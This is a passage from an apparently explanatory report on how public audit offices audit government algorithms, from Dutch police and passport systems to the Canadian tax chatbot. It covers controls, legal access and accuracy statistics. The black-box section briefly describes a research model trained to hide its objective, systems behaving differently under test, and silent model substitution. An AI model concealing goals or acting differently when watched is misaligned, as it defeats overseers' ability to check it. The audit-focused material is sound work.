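The police did not check for bias in a system they used to forecast where and when the risk of incidents was high. This is a serious gap because a forecast built on police records may reflect where officers have patrolled as well as where crime has happened. However, the finding does not show whether the forecasts were biased.

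The auditors also warned that dropping an algorithm has drawbacks. The Social Insurance Bank, which pays state pensions and other benefits, had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets. Staff then had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Finding weak controls around an algorithm therefore doesn't show that the agency would do better without it.

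### iTrechter: good controls and an unknown result

The Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer in Dutch) has continued to examine algorithms in its annual audits of ministries. *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026) includes an especially informative case on iTrechter, which the Dutch police use to search data from sensors such as number-plate cameras for signs of crime.

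A camera scans every vehicle that passes. The software compares the data with profiles of behaviour that police associate with certain kinds of crime, and sends an alert when a vehicle fits a profile. Officers then decide which alerts to follow up, but they must also see other suspicious behaviour before they can use their police powers. The auditors looked at how the Flexible Intervention Team, which works mainly on motorways, used the system.

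The auditors checked 48 risks under four headings: governance, data and model, privacy, and IT. The police controlled most of these risks well or partly. Before the police use a profile, several departments consider whether it is lawful and suitable, and a public prosecutor has to approve it. The team often discusses its profiles with the people who build them, so it can correct mistakes quickly. No profile may stay in use for more than a year.

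Several controls were missing or weak. The police had not carried out a data protection assessment, a written analysis of the privacy risks and how to reduce them. The law required one because iTrechter processes personal data on a large scale. The software was out of date, and the police had been trying to replace it for five years. They could not fully demonstrate that all the IT systems behind iTrechter were secure.

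Members of parliament asked for more detail, and the auditors replied in the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Beantwoording vragen Tweede Kamer over het Verantwoordingsonderzoek 2025* (2026). Every profile the auditors had examined had a clear purpose, but for about half of them the police had not explicitly explained why they needed the personal data they used. The police gave objective reasons for the characteristics in each profile, which reduces the risk of direct discrimination, where a profile singles out a group by name. However, the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, where a profile uses a seemingly neutral trait that is more common in one group.

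The police told the auditors that tools like iTrechter were very valuable. But the police did not track what happened after alerts from the profiles this team used, so it was impossible to say how many alerts officers had followed up or how many of those had produced results. The Algemene Rekenkamer noted that this lack of tracking was not general practice in the police, so the finding applies only to these profiles.

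Even a simple record would have helped, though it would not have settled the matter. Suppose the system sends 1,000 alerts in a month, officers follow up 100, and they find an offence in 30 of those, a success rate of 30%. But officers will have picked the alerts that looked most promising, and the results for the other 900 are unknown. If none of those vehicles was involved in an offence, the success rate for all alerts is 3%, and if all of them were, it is 93%. The record would also omit offenders who drove past without setting off an alert.

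Without a record of what happens after alerts, some of the good controls are also weaker than they look. The prosecutor has to judge whether a profile justifies the intrusion on drivers' privacy, which depends partly on how often it leads police to real offences. The police say they try to refine a profile if they notice that it wrongly picks out a particular group, but without that record they have to rely on what officers happen to see and remember. The auditors were right to give the police credit for these procedures, but the procedures can't show whether iTrechter works.

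### An algorithm for customs checks

The same round of audits covered an algorithm that Dutch customs uses to help check strategic goods, broadly those with possible military uses, as they pass through the Netherlands. The policy aims to keep these goods out of the wrong hands. The Algemene Rekenkamer's *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) found that the country had set up the checks its international obligations required, but that the algorithm needed improvement and that it was hard to establish how far the checks prevented misuse abroad. The report rated the policy "matig", roughly "mediocre".

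Customs has a harder measurement problem than the police. The police could start by recording what officers found when they followed up an alert, and an auditor can reasonably criticise them for not doing so. Strategic goods may be misused months later in another country, by people who will try to hide it, so customs could keep excellent records and still not know how much misuse its checks prevented.

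### Two tax agencies

Audits of controls can cover many systems at once. In February 2025, the Australian National Audit Office reported on AI at the Australian Taxation Office, which had 43 AI models in use. The tax office had not completed a data ethics assessment for 74% of them. The auditors judged its arrangements "partly effective".

Another auditor could easily verify the 74% figure by counting the completed assessments. The figure is good evidence that the tax office was not following a step meant to catch ethical problems. But it would fall to zero if staff completed every missing assessment, even if no model changed.

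The US tax agency had a similar gap. In September 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which audits the IRS from within the Treasury, reported that the IRS had not assessed some of its AI risks. This finding, too, is about a missing step, and the systems may turn out to be harmless.

### How much an audit of controls is worth

The main argument for auditing controls is that it scales. A small team can check whether 43 models have an ethics assessment. To measure the accuracy of those models, the team would have to find the right answers for a sample of cases for each one, and those answers may not exist. Auditors can also examine many controls without seeing how the model works, which matters if a supplier refuses to reveal this. They can read contracts, meeting notes, access records and test reports, and ask officials what they would do if the system failed.

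Controls can also remain useful when the system changes. The housing ministry's bias test covered an old version of its tool, which the supplier had since updated twice. A rule requiring a new test after every update would apply to future versions too. An auditor who finds that the ministry follows such a rule has some evidence that future versions will be tested, which a single test result can't provide.

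Auditors who look only at results can miss problems. The National Audit Office's *How to audit artificial intelligence models* warns that developers often focus on improving a few numerical measures and neglect legal compliance, transparency and fairness. The officials who will use the model may also fail to explain their needs to the developers. Neither problem would show up in a high accuracy figure, but an auditor might find both by comparing the project's documents with what the officials wanted.

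Weak controls may also point to problems elsewhere. One of the Dutch auditors told van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen that when the team found problems in governance, it often found them in other areas too. For instance, bodies that did not properly monitor an algorithm's performance often also had no evidence that they had reduced the model's risks. This seems plausible, but it is an impression from a small number of audits, and part of the connection is automatic, since a body that keeps few records will do badly in every area.

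The main objection to auditing controls is that it can reward paperwork. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that audits of algorithms can't reliably hold anyone to account without clear answers about who audits what, why and how. Without those answers, an agency, like the minister in the earlier example, could present an audit of its procedures as proof that its system was fair.

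This can happen even when agencies are honest. Van Noordt and Meijer-van Leijsen describe an organisation where a small team was trying to finish more than fifty data protection assessments. A team under that pressure might reasonably focus on getting the forms done. They also report that organisations greatly improved their documentation of data processing after the audits. This is useful because officials and auditors need to know what data a system uses. But an audit based on documents is most likely to produce this kind of improvement, whether or not the systems themselves get better.

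Published checklists have a similar effect. The British office wants its catalogue to help public bodies avoid surprises at audit. That is sensible if a body responds by testing its system before launch, but less useful if officials just write a document for each item on the list. Auditors who only check that the documents exist will find it hard to tell which of these happened.

Auditors can test each control by asking what it changed. If the housing ministry has an ethics assessment for its tool, they can ask whether anyone altered or delayed the tool because of it. If the ministry has a monitoring report, they can ask for a month when the numbers were bad and see what staff did next. A ministry with 20 assessments that never led to a change may have excellent systems, but more likely nobody takes the assessments seriously.

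Audit offices can also decide that strong controls elsewhere do not make up for missing information about results. iTrechter did well on most of the 48 risks, yet the police could not say what its alerts had led to. For a system that affects people's rights, it would be reasonable to require the agency to record outcomes before the system can get a good overall rating, unless the agency has no realistic way to observe them, as with strategic goods.

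Nobody knows exactly how much good controls improve results, but audit offices could find out. An office that had checked the controls around 43 models could then test the results of five or six. Most should be models with weak controls and large effects on people, where auditors would expect the most harm. One or two should have excellent controls. If those made as many mistakes as the others, the office would know to give less weight to good controls in future audits.

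## What auditors can see when the model is closed to them

Auditors need access to a system, or at least its records, to test what it does and not just the controls around it. INTOSAI treats such access as part of an audit office's independence, and its Mexico Declaration of 2007 calls for unrestricted access to information, so that auditors can get every document they need directly and on time. The declaration isn't law, so auditors can demand only what their own country's statutes allow. In the US and UK, auditors' access rights are much stronger against government agencies than against the companies that supply them.

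### Records that agencies hold

Under the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, GAO may obtain the agency records it needs for its audits and evaluations. If an agency doesn't produce a record within a reasonable time, the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, can write to the head of the agency. The agency must then describe the record and give its reason for withholding it within 20 days. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, it can report the refusal to the president and Congress, wait another 20 days, and sue.

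For a long time, it was unclear whether GAO could sue to obtain agency records. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, ruling that the Comptroller General lacked standing. In 2017 Congress expressly authorised GAO to sue for agency records.

GAO still can't sue in three situations. The first is when the record concerns activities the president has designated as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. The second is when a statute specifically exempts the record from disclosure to GAO. The third is when the president or the director of OMB certifies that disclosure would substantially impair the government's operations, which they can do only for certain kinds of record, such as internal deliberations and law enforcement files. Unless a statute requires the agency to withhold the record, it may still be free to cooperate,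 but GAO can't force it to.

Personal data is less of an obstacle than officials sometimes suggest. Under the U.S. Code's *Access to certain information*, nothing in the Social Security Act limits GAO's right to inspect records. GAO must keep what it receives as confidential as the agency would, and its staff face the same penalties for leaks. Tax returns are more restricted, and GAO can see them only as far as tax secrecy law allows, according to the U.S. Code's *Audit of Internal Revenue Service and Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, and Firearms* (1999). An auditor checking whether a model picks the right returns would need to see those returns, so that law could limit the audit.

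Britain's *National Audit Act 1983* gives the head of the National Audit Office access at all reasonable times to any document the office reasonably requires for a value-for-money study. Whoever holds the document must also explain it if asked. The Act's section on access has no exception for personal data, but it covers only documents "in the custody or under the control of" the body under examination, or of a local authority that body funds.

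### Records that suppliers hold

That limit could keep auditors from seeing the rent-support tool's test results if the housing ministry's supplier keeps them on its own computers. The ministry wouldn't have custody of them, and it would probably control them only if its contract let it demand them. The 1983 Act does allow studies of some public bodies that get more than half their income from public funds. But payments for goods and services don't count towards that half, so selling a lot of software to the government doesn't bring a company within the Act.

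The rules differ for other British audits. For audits of a department's accounts, the provision headed *Comptroller and Auditor General* places a duty on anyone who holds or controls the relevant documents. Auditors of English local authorities have even wider rights. *Auditors' right to documents and information* gives them a right to documents that relate to the authority. *Access to information, data security and confidentiality*, from PSAA, the company that appoints many of these auditors, explains that this right extends to the authority's contractors and partners. A local auditor could therefore demand documents from a council's software supplier, while the National Audit Office might have no right to see similar documents in a study of a ministry.

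In the United States, GAO can subpoena a company's records only where a law or an agreement, usually the contract, already gives it access. The U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts § 4706* requires contracts that agencies award without sealed bids to let GAO examine records, including computer data, that "directly pertain to" the contract and involve transactions relating to it. GAO may also interview the company's current employees about those transactions.

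A similar term applies to commercial products, such as an off-the-shelf AI assistant. The standard wording is in the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Contract Terms and Conditions Required To Implement Statutes or Executive Orders* (2026). The contractor must make its records available at its own offices at reasonable times, according to the Federal Register's *Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2025).

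There are several gaps in GAO's right:

- It doesn't apply to small contracts, and it ends three years after the final payment.
- The supplier doesn't have to create or keep records that it wouldn't otherwise keep. If it never logs the tool's errors, GAO can't make it start.
- An agency can leave the term out of a contract with a foreign supplier if it decides that this serves the public interest. GAO normally has to agree, but not if the supplier is a foreign government or if foreign law prevents the supplier from opening its records.
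- A US court can enforce a subpoena only against someone who lives, does business or can be found in its district, which may put a supplier with no American office out of reach.

GAO has already fought a long court case over the words "directly pertain to". In 1974 it asked the drug company Merck for the cost records behind four government contracts. Merck, which had sold standard products at prices based on its public catalogue, refused. In *Bowsher v. Merck* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court held that GAO could see Merck's direct costs, such as materials and labour, but not its spending on research and development, marketing, distribution or administration, unless Merck had allocated that spending to the contracts. Congress had inserted the word "directly" in 1951 after one member objected to "snooping", so the Court weighed GAO's need for the records against the company's privacy. The government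 argued that GAO couldn't judge a price in an industry like Merck's without knowing the indirect costs. The Court replied that Congress had accepted that drawback and that only Congress could change the law.

A company that sells the same AI model to everyone at list price is in much the same position as Merck. Logs of how the model handled an agency's own cases probably pertain directly to the contract. Records of how the company trained the model look more like research and development. *Merck* was about costs, so it doesn't settle whether GAO could demand code, training data or test results, but a supplier could make a respectable argument for refusing.

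Legislatures can widen these powers. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress let GAO interview contractors' staff and see the records of private companies that received pandemic aid, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Congress could give GAO the same access to companies whose software helps decide who gets a benefit.

### Four reasons why auditors can't see inside

When auditors report that they couldn't examine a system, they may mean any of four things:

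- The law forbids access, for example because the system serves foreign intelligence. Only the legislature can change that.
- The contract doesn't provide for access. The ministry can ask for better terms when it next buys or renews.
- The agency doesn't have the information either. It has been using a system that it can't check, which is a failing whatever the system turns out to do.
- The auditors have access but nobody can interpret what they see. They need experts, or a different kind of test.

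Auditors can usually tell the four apart by asking for specifics, although people often call them all "the black box problem" or blame commercial secrecy for them. An official who says the law prevents disclosure should be able to name the law, and one who blames the contract should be able to show the clause. If the official has never seen the material, the auditors have learned something about the ministry's oversight as well as the supplier's openness.

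When the Dutch audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer) audited nine algorithms in 2022, it saw the models in use at most of the organisations and could explain in outline how they worked. *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the full Dutch report, concludes that algorithms are often not black boxes for auditors. But seven of the nine were technically simple, including three decision trees that followed written rules. A general-purpose model has billions of parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and even its developers can't predict its answers by reading those numbers. The Dutch finding is good evidence against officials' claims that algorithms are inherently impossible to inspect, but it doesn't show much about how auditors would cope with a large language model.

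### The passport-photo algorithm

The exception in the Dutch audit was the algorithm that the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced to a supplier. It helps assess whether photographs are good enough for passports and other identity documents.

The contract had no clear terms about the algorithm, so the office itself couldn't see how it worked or check whether it still did its job. No law barred the auditors' access, but the office couldn't tell them which variables the algorithm used because it didn't know. At the other eight organisations, the auditors could establish whether the algorithm used nationality or something closely related to it and, if so, whether it needed to.

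The auditors therefore couldn't rule out bias, such as the algorithm rejecting photographs of people of a certain nationality more often. They had no evidence of this, but the Netherlands Court of Audit warned that the office's inability to check the algorithm could lead to discrimination.

The office replied through its parent ministry. According to Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (2022), it had already fixed its checks on the supplier, which could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. It had also carried out the missing privacy assessment. The office said the algorithm checked how the photograph was positioned and cropped, not who the person was, and that an official always made the final decision and could overrule it. It also said that neither the public nor the authorities that issue the documents had complained.

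These are sensible improvements, but none of them shows whether the algorithm judges photographs correctly. The office may know that the supplier has released a new version without knowing whether it is better than the old one. An algorithm that measures only the position of a face may still measure some faces less accurately than others. Officials can overrule a wrong rejection only if they notice it, and an applicant whose photograph fails may get another one taken without knowing that software was involved.

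The office could have learned much more without opening the algorithm. It could have asked trained staff to pick 2,000 acceptable photographs, with enough from each demographic group, and counted how many the algorithm rejected. The supplier would only have needed to provide a way to submit photographs. In the UK, people outside the government noticed a problem with a similar tool from its results alone. Biometric Update's *A year later and UK passport biometric face scan system* reported in 2020 that the government's photo checker was still rejecting more pictures of women with darker skin than of anyone else.

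A public laboratory can also do the testing. The US standards agency NIST invites developers to submit algorithms that assess the quality of face photographs, and runs them on its own sets of images. It scores how well they detect features such as the angle of the head and whether the eyes are open (NIST, 2023). Developers don't have to publish their code, but they must submit an algorithm, and that version may not be the one a passport office uses.

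### What each level of access can settle

Auditors who can't see everything may still see enough, depending on which claim they want to check.

| What auditors can see | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, such as the contract and test reports | Whether the agency took the steps it says it took, and what it asked the supplier to provide | Whether the test results are right and still apply |
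| Logs of past decisions | How often the system flagged people, and which version handled which case | Whether those decisions were right, unless someone has established the right answers |
| Live queries | How the system responds to inputs that the auditors choose | Why it responds that way, and whether it treats real cases the same |
| The developer's test data | Whether the agency's accuracy figure can be reproduced, and whether the test cases resemble real ones | How the system does on cases unlike the test data |
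| Code and parameters | What information the system uses and any written rules it follows | How a large model will respond to new inputs, unless the auditors also run it |

Auditors who can't examine a model can still check some claims about it against its logs. If a housing ministry claims that its tool sends only one application in ten to an official, auditors with a complete log can count the referrals. But the log has to include the tool's output as well as the final decision. If it records only that the ministry refused an application, auditors can't tell whether the tool or the official was responsible. The log should also show which version of the tool handled each application, because a rate for the whole year may average a good version with a bad one.

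Live queries give auditors black-box access: they can enter inputs and see outputs, but not the code, parameters or training data. This lets them run experiments, such as submitting an old application along with a copy in which only the applicant's place of birth is changed. If the tool consistently holds back one version and not the other, place of birth affects the result, even if the supplier claims otherwise in its manual.

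It is much harder to show in this way that a detail never matters. Suppose the tool treats place of birth as suspicious only in combination with a certain postcode and family size, and this affects one application in 5,000. Auditors who tried 1,000 randomly chosen applications would have about an 82% chance of missing it. If a programmer had written the rule explicitly, someone who could read the code might find it in minutes.

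Queries also may not show how the system behaves in real use. The supplier may give auditors a test account that runs a newer version than the one the ministry uses, perhaps without meaning to mislead anyone. A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Resubmitting old applications and comparing the results with the logged ones helps with both problems. Some models give varying answers to the same input, so a difference doesn't prove deception, but it needs an explanation.

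Auditors who have the developer's test data can rerun the test behind an accuracy figure. They can also look for problems that are unlikely to appear in a report, such as developers leaving out incomplete applications because those were hard to score. If a third of real applications are incomplete, the figure may be calculated correctly and still give a poor idea of how the tool performs.

Code and parameters, which come last in the table, aren't always the best evidence. Auditors can read the rules of a decision tree, like the one the Dutch government used for rent allowance, and know nearly everything about what it will do with a given application. A large language model's parameters mainly help by letting experts run as many tests as they like, study the model's internal activity, and confirm which version they have. Experts would still need logs to find out what happened to actual applicants.

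### Research on black-box audits

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that auditors who can see inside a model can search for failures more efficiently and better explain the ones they find. It also recommends giving auditors documents and data from the model's development, which can reveal problems that no one would think to test for.

An experiment the following year supports this. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue an aim it would not reveal, and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found the hidden aim. The fourth could only send queries, and failed. The experiment covered only one model and four teams, and because the fourth team lacked both the parameters and the training data,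 we can't tell which mattered more. It was also a hard test, because the researchers had hidden the aim deliberately, whereas most audits of government systems look for more ordinary faults.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) examined whether customers can tell when a supplier has quietly replaced the model they are paying for with a cheaper one. Tests that used only the text of the answers had trouble detecting subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model. If a ministry buys its AI as an online service, an auditor who tests the model in March may therefore be unable to tell from its answers whether the same model is still handling applications in April.

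Black-box tests are still generally enough to refute a claim about typical results. Suppose the ministry says its tool is right 90% of the time, and auditors run 400 typical new cases through it and find that it gets 280 right. The true rate is probably between 65% and 75%, so the auditors can say the claim is wrong for the version they tested without knowing how the tool works inside. Black-box tests give much weaker support to a claim that something never happens, or that it still won't happen after the next update.

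### Ways to get more access

The cheapest remedy is a better contract, and governments can use it now. After its 2021 audit, the Netherlands Court of Audit advised ministries to write their arrangements with outside suppliers into the contract, including who is liable for what, and offered its framework as a source of requirements. For the rent-support tool, the contract could require the supplier to hand over its test results, give notice of every update and provide an account for running test cases. The audit office should have these rights as well as the ministry. The main difficulty is that a small ministry buying a standard product from a very large company may have to accept its terms, so governments would probably do better to negotiate them centrally. New clauses also won't cover existing contracts until they come up for renewal.

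A ministry can also often keep decision logs, recording what it sends to a system and what comes back, without the supplier's help. These logs take up storage and raise privacy concerns, since they may hold medical or financial details about thousands of people. The ministry could reduce both problems by keeping full records for only a random sample of cases. A sample is enough to estimate most rates, but it may not be enough to find rare errors or explain why a particular person was refused.

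Outside experts can help when auditors have access but can't interpret what they see. Audit offices already hire specialists for other subjects. For AI, the people who know a model best may work for its supplier or hope to, so auditors have to ask about such ties. Auditors also need to understand the expert's work well enough to defend it, because the audit office remains responsible for the conclusion.

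If a supplier is afraid of losing trade secrets, it can offer supervised access. The auditors or their experts visit its premises, read the code on one of its computers and leave without a copy. Courts have used similar arrangements for years in software disputes, and American contractors already have to show GAO their financial records at their own offices. Supervised access works well for reading code but is less well established for testing a large model, since the experts need days of computer time on equipment the supplier controls and have to confirm that they are testing the same model the ministry uses.

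Cryptography could eventually solve that last problem. The supplier first publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model's parameters. If the supplier later changed the parameters, they would no longer match the string. With each output, the supplier's software also produces a mathematical proof that the committed model gives that output for that input. The auditor can check the proof quickly without seeing the parameters. If experts have tested the committed model under supervision, the proofs show that the same model handled the real applications.

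Cryptographic proof of which model ran is still mostly a research technique. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that their system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for checking every decision, though it might be fast enough for a sample. Some processors can certify which program they ran much faster, but auditors then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer. Neither method shows that an output was right or that the application data was true.

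### What auditors do when the answer is no

Auditors who are refused access should first get the reason in writing. They can then look for another way to answer the question, perhaps from appeals, complaints or the ministry's own logs. Going to court usually makes sense only after that. In the *Merck* case, nearly nine years passed between GAO's demand and the Supreme Court's decision. Cost records from 1973 were still useful in 1983, but few agencies will still be using today's AI model in nine years. Legal powers are therefore probably most useful for encouraging suppliers to settle early.

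If every method fails, auditors report that they can't reach a conclusion. The Netherlands Court of Audit did this in 2021 after looking for evidence about one algorithm and finding none. The responsible minister had no information on the algorithm's quality or on the documents meant to show that it met the relevant standards, and referred the auditors to the supplier. The Court reported this, which was more useful than omitting the algorithm.

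It did much the same with the passport photographs a year later. It reached no conclusion on whether the algorithm discriminated, but found that the office's controls did not meet its framework, partly because the office couldn't check the algorithm.

Auditors who had no way to look for bias could truthfully write "We found no evidence of bias", and most readers would take it as good news. The auditors should instead report that they couldn't test for bias, and state what they asked for, who refused and on what grounds. If they narrowed the audit because of the refusal, they should also give the original question so that readers can see what went unanswered.

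Sometimes auditors see everything but the public doesn't. Australian law allows the government to have parts of an audit report removed to protect national security. According to Biometric Update's *Parts of audit on cancelled Australian NEC biometrics contract could be redacted*, the government first used this power in 2018, on an audit that severely criticised the cost of a contract for combat vehicles. Redaction soon came up again over an audit of a cancelled biometrics contract. An official at the agency involved denied any "obstructionism" and said the agency was only protecting its data. In such cases, readers need to know whether the removed parts contained technical secrets or the auditors' opinion of the contract.

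A refusal also leaves the ministry to decide whether to go on using the system. After the Dutch audit of nine algorithms, the responsible minister asked whether the six that had failed could safely stay in use while the organisations fixed them. Those who answered were mainly the organisations' and ministries' own information and privacy officers, and all six stayed in use. The identity office argued that switching its algorithm off would let bad photographs through and cause people trouble at borders. It may well have been right, but it had only just been told that it couldn't verify how well the algorithm judged photographs. It would have been reasonable to keep the algorithm running on condition that someone independent tested it within a few months.

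## Testing claims that a system is accurate

Auditors can test a system's accuracy without examining how it works. They need its outputs for a set of cases and an independently established right answer for each case, and they count how often the two match. For a chatbot that answers tax questions, auditors can compare its replies with answers taken from tax law and official guidance. The main difficulties are establishing the right answers and finding enough cases that resemble real ones.

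### Three ways to run the test

The simplest way to test accuracy is to pose as a user. Auditors write questions they already know the answers to, put them to the service and score the replies. They have long done this with human staff. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), for example, sent people unannounced to American tax help centres to ask one of three set questions. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *TIGTA Made 91 Surprise Visits to IRS Taxpayer Assistance Centers*, on 20 visits staff gave a wrong answer to the question about recovering a share of a joint tax refund.

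For TIGTA's *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), auditors tested a chatbot that the IRS uses to answer questions about unpaid tax. The chatbot works from scripts, so they could follow its menus from the first prompt to the end. They tested 206 paths through the menus and found 29 responses that needed improvement, some because of broken links. They also typed in 53 search terms, and the chatbot failed to recognise or adequately answer 44 of them. The IRS had never assessed the accuracy of its chat services. The chatbot asked users whether its answers had helped, but officials did not collect the replies.

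Auditors can also draw a random sample of past cases from the system's records, ask qualified people to decide each one again, and compare the results. These people shouldn't see the system's answer first, because it may influence theirs. This method uses real cases, but it depends on good records. For example, the US Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found reports in which one IRS employee was handling 603 live chats at once, although the software allowed only three.

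Auditors can test a system's predictions by waiting and comparing them with what happened. The usual problem is that agencies look only at the cases the system flagged. Dutch police didn't even track the outcomes of iTrechter's alerts.

Suppose the housing ministry's rent-support tool handles 10,000 applications and flags 1,000 of them. Officials check all 1,000 and find errors in 250. To find out what the tool missed, auditors check 300 of the other 9,000 applications, chosen at random, and find errors in six. That 2% rate suggests the tool missed about 180 errors in total. The tool therefore caught about 58% of the errors, although with a sample of 300 the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 75%.

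The ministry could also truthfully say that the tool was correct about 91% of the time, because it passed so many applications that had no errors. But a tool that flagged nothing would have been correct about 96% of the time. When errors are rare, a single accuracy figure can make a useless system look good, so auditors should report how many of the errors the system catches and how many of its flags are correct.

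Predictions can also change what happens. If the ministry predicts that a tenant will fall behind with the rent and then helps them, the tenant may pay on time, and a correct prediction will look wrong. Few audit offices, if any, seem to have matched an AI system's predictions to later outcomes, perhaps because it takes a long time and requires officials to check cases they would otherwise leave alone.

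### Canada's audit of its tax agency

The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025) used the first two methods. The audit was mainly about telephone staff, but it included a small test of the agency's chatbot, Charlie. The main criterion was the Taxpayer Bill of Rights, which promises callers complete, accurate, clear and timely information.

Between February and May 2025, the auditors called the agency 167 times, including 17 calls to a line for the northern territories. They asked up to five general questions, none of which required an employee to look at a taxpayer's account. The results were poor:

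| Subject | Accurate answers | Complete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 17% |
| Benefits | 56% | 33% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 31% |

The auditors also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 on each subject. Staff did much better when callers asked about their own accounts, answering accurately 93% of the time for individual taxes, 98% for benefits and 71% for business taxes. They answered general questions about individual taxes accurately 50% of the time, but the published percentages are consistent with only eight such calls, so this figure is very uncertain.

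Evaluators in the agency's own quality programme listen to calls and score them. The agency had reported accuracy and quality rates above 87% since 2019. The auditors reviewed 51 of these evaluations and mostly agreed about accuracy but not about completeness. The agency had rated 87% of the individual-tax calls both accurate and complete, while the auditors judged 84% accurate and 74% complete. One evaluator had marked a call as accurate after assessing only one of the answers, and the others were wrong.

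How the agency assessed its staff may help explain the results. Accuracy and completeness made up 9% of an employee's performance score, while call length and keeping to the schedule made up 45%.

Finally, the auditors put six questions to Charlie, two on each subject, and it got two right. Other AI tools publicly available online got five right. The auditors did not publish the questions, name the other tools, give the date of the test or explain what counted as accurate. They also did not explain how they combined the answers of several tools into a single score.

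At a committee hearing, the MP Anthony Housefather asked why Charlie, the government's specialised tool, had done worse than publicly available tools. Karen Hogan, the Auditor General, replied that Charlie had only general information about personal income tax, so it did poorly on business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. She declined to say whether the agency should replace or improve it, because that was management's decision.

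### The government's objection

The agency said in October 2025 that it accepted the audit's findings. On 4 December, Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, told MPs that he accepted the report but not its accuracy figures. He argued that the audit's 167 calls were a poor sample when the agency receives 30 million a year. He also said the agency's own 100,000 annual checks put accuracy at "basically" 90% (Morrison, 2025, *Secretary of State for CRA pushes back against auditor general's findings*).

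The comparison with 30 million calls is a weak argument because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the sample's size, unless it covers a large part of the population. If about 50 of the test calls were about individual taxes, a result of 17% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. A service that was 90% accurate on those questions would almost never score that low.

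Long would have made a better argument by focusing on which calls the auditors made. All their questions were general, but the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), a set of briefing notes, classifies about 80% of the agency's calls as account-specific. If that share holds for individual taxes, and staff correctly answer 93% of account-specific questions and 17% of general ones, their overall accuracy is about 78%, well below 90% but far above 17%.

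The agency's larger sample is also inconclusive, because its own evaluators scored the calls and the notes give the same 94% accuracy rate for account-specific calls in one place and for all 130,000 reviewed calls in another. Both can be true only if staff were about as accurate on general questions, which the audit gives good reason to doubt.

Auditors who put the same few questions to hundreds of employees learn a lot about how staff answer those questions, but not whether the questions are typical. More calls wouldn't fix this limitation of the audit. The finding that staff often got basic tax questions wrong still seems sound, but it shouldn't be quoted as the accuracy of the whole telephone service.

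### What Charlie's six answers can show

Long's complaint about sample size applies much more strongly to the chatbot. Charlie gave two right answers out of six, or 33%, but the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 70% (using the Wilson method, a standard formula that works fairly well for small samples). So we can't tell from this test whether Charlie was usually right or usually wrong.

Even six questions can provide evidence against a claim of very high accuracy. If Charlie were right 90% of the time, the chance of exactly two right answers out of six would be 15 × 0.9² × 0.1⁴, or about 0.12%, where 15 is the number of ways to choose which two answers are right. Adding the chances of one or no right answers gives about 0.13%, or about once in 800 tries.

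The agency told parliament that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had been 70% for a period, according to *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). A chatbot that was right 70% of the time would do as badly as Charlie did in the audit in about 7% of such tests, so the audit casts some doubt on that figure but does not refute it.

The gap between Charlie and the public tools could also be chance. Together they gave seven right answers out of 12, split five and two. If both were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.24). Statisticians usually want less than 5% before they call a difference significant. Fisher's test assumes the two sets of answers are independent, although both came from the same questions, but a test designed for matched questions would give a p-value of at least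 0.25.

The public tools may well have been better, since they could answer questions about business taxes, about which Charlie had little or no information. But the scores alone don't establish that explanation, which comes from knowing how Charlie worked.

The six questions were almost certainly not representative of what people ask Charlie, although all these calculations treat them as a random sample. Two of the six were about business taxes, but business income tax was among several subjects that drew only thousands of questions over the year. Nardi reports that people asked Charlie more than 430,000 questions about the agency's electronic services between February and April 2025. Individual taxes accounted for hundreds of thousands more in the months before the filing deadline.

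If Charlie got both individual-tax questions right, its main fault was covering too few subjects. If it got both wrong, it was failing at the job the agency built it for. These problems would need different remedies, and the auditors could have shown readers which one Charlie had by publishing its score for each subject.

### How many questions are enough

To estimate accuracy to within a chosen margin, auditors can use a simple formula for the number of questions: 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m². Here p is the accuracy they expect, m is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. For a system they expect to be about 90% accurate, they need:

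| Margin of error | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 10 percentage points either way | 35 |
| 5 points | 139 |
| 3 points | 385 |
| 1 point | 3,458 |

Greater precision soon requires many more questions, but 385 isn't many for a national audit office. If an expert needs ten minutes to score each answer, the whole set takes about eight working days. Someone also has to establish the right answers, which may take longer, but auditors can reuse them in later tests.

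Auditors need fewer questions if they only want to know whether a claim is badly wrong. Suppose an agency claims its system is 90% accurate, and the auditors ask 50 representative questions and reject the claim if the system gets 40 or fewer right. A system that is 90% accurate would fail this test about 2.5% of the time, while one that is 70% accurate would fail about 96% of the time. With 50 questions instead of six, the Canadian auditors could have drawn a much firmer conclusion about Charlie.

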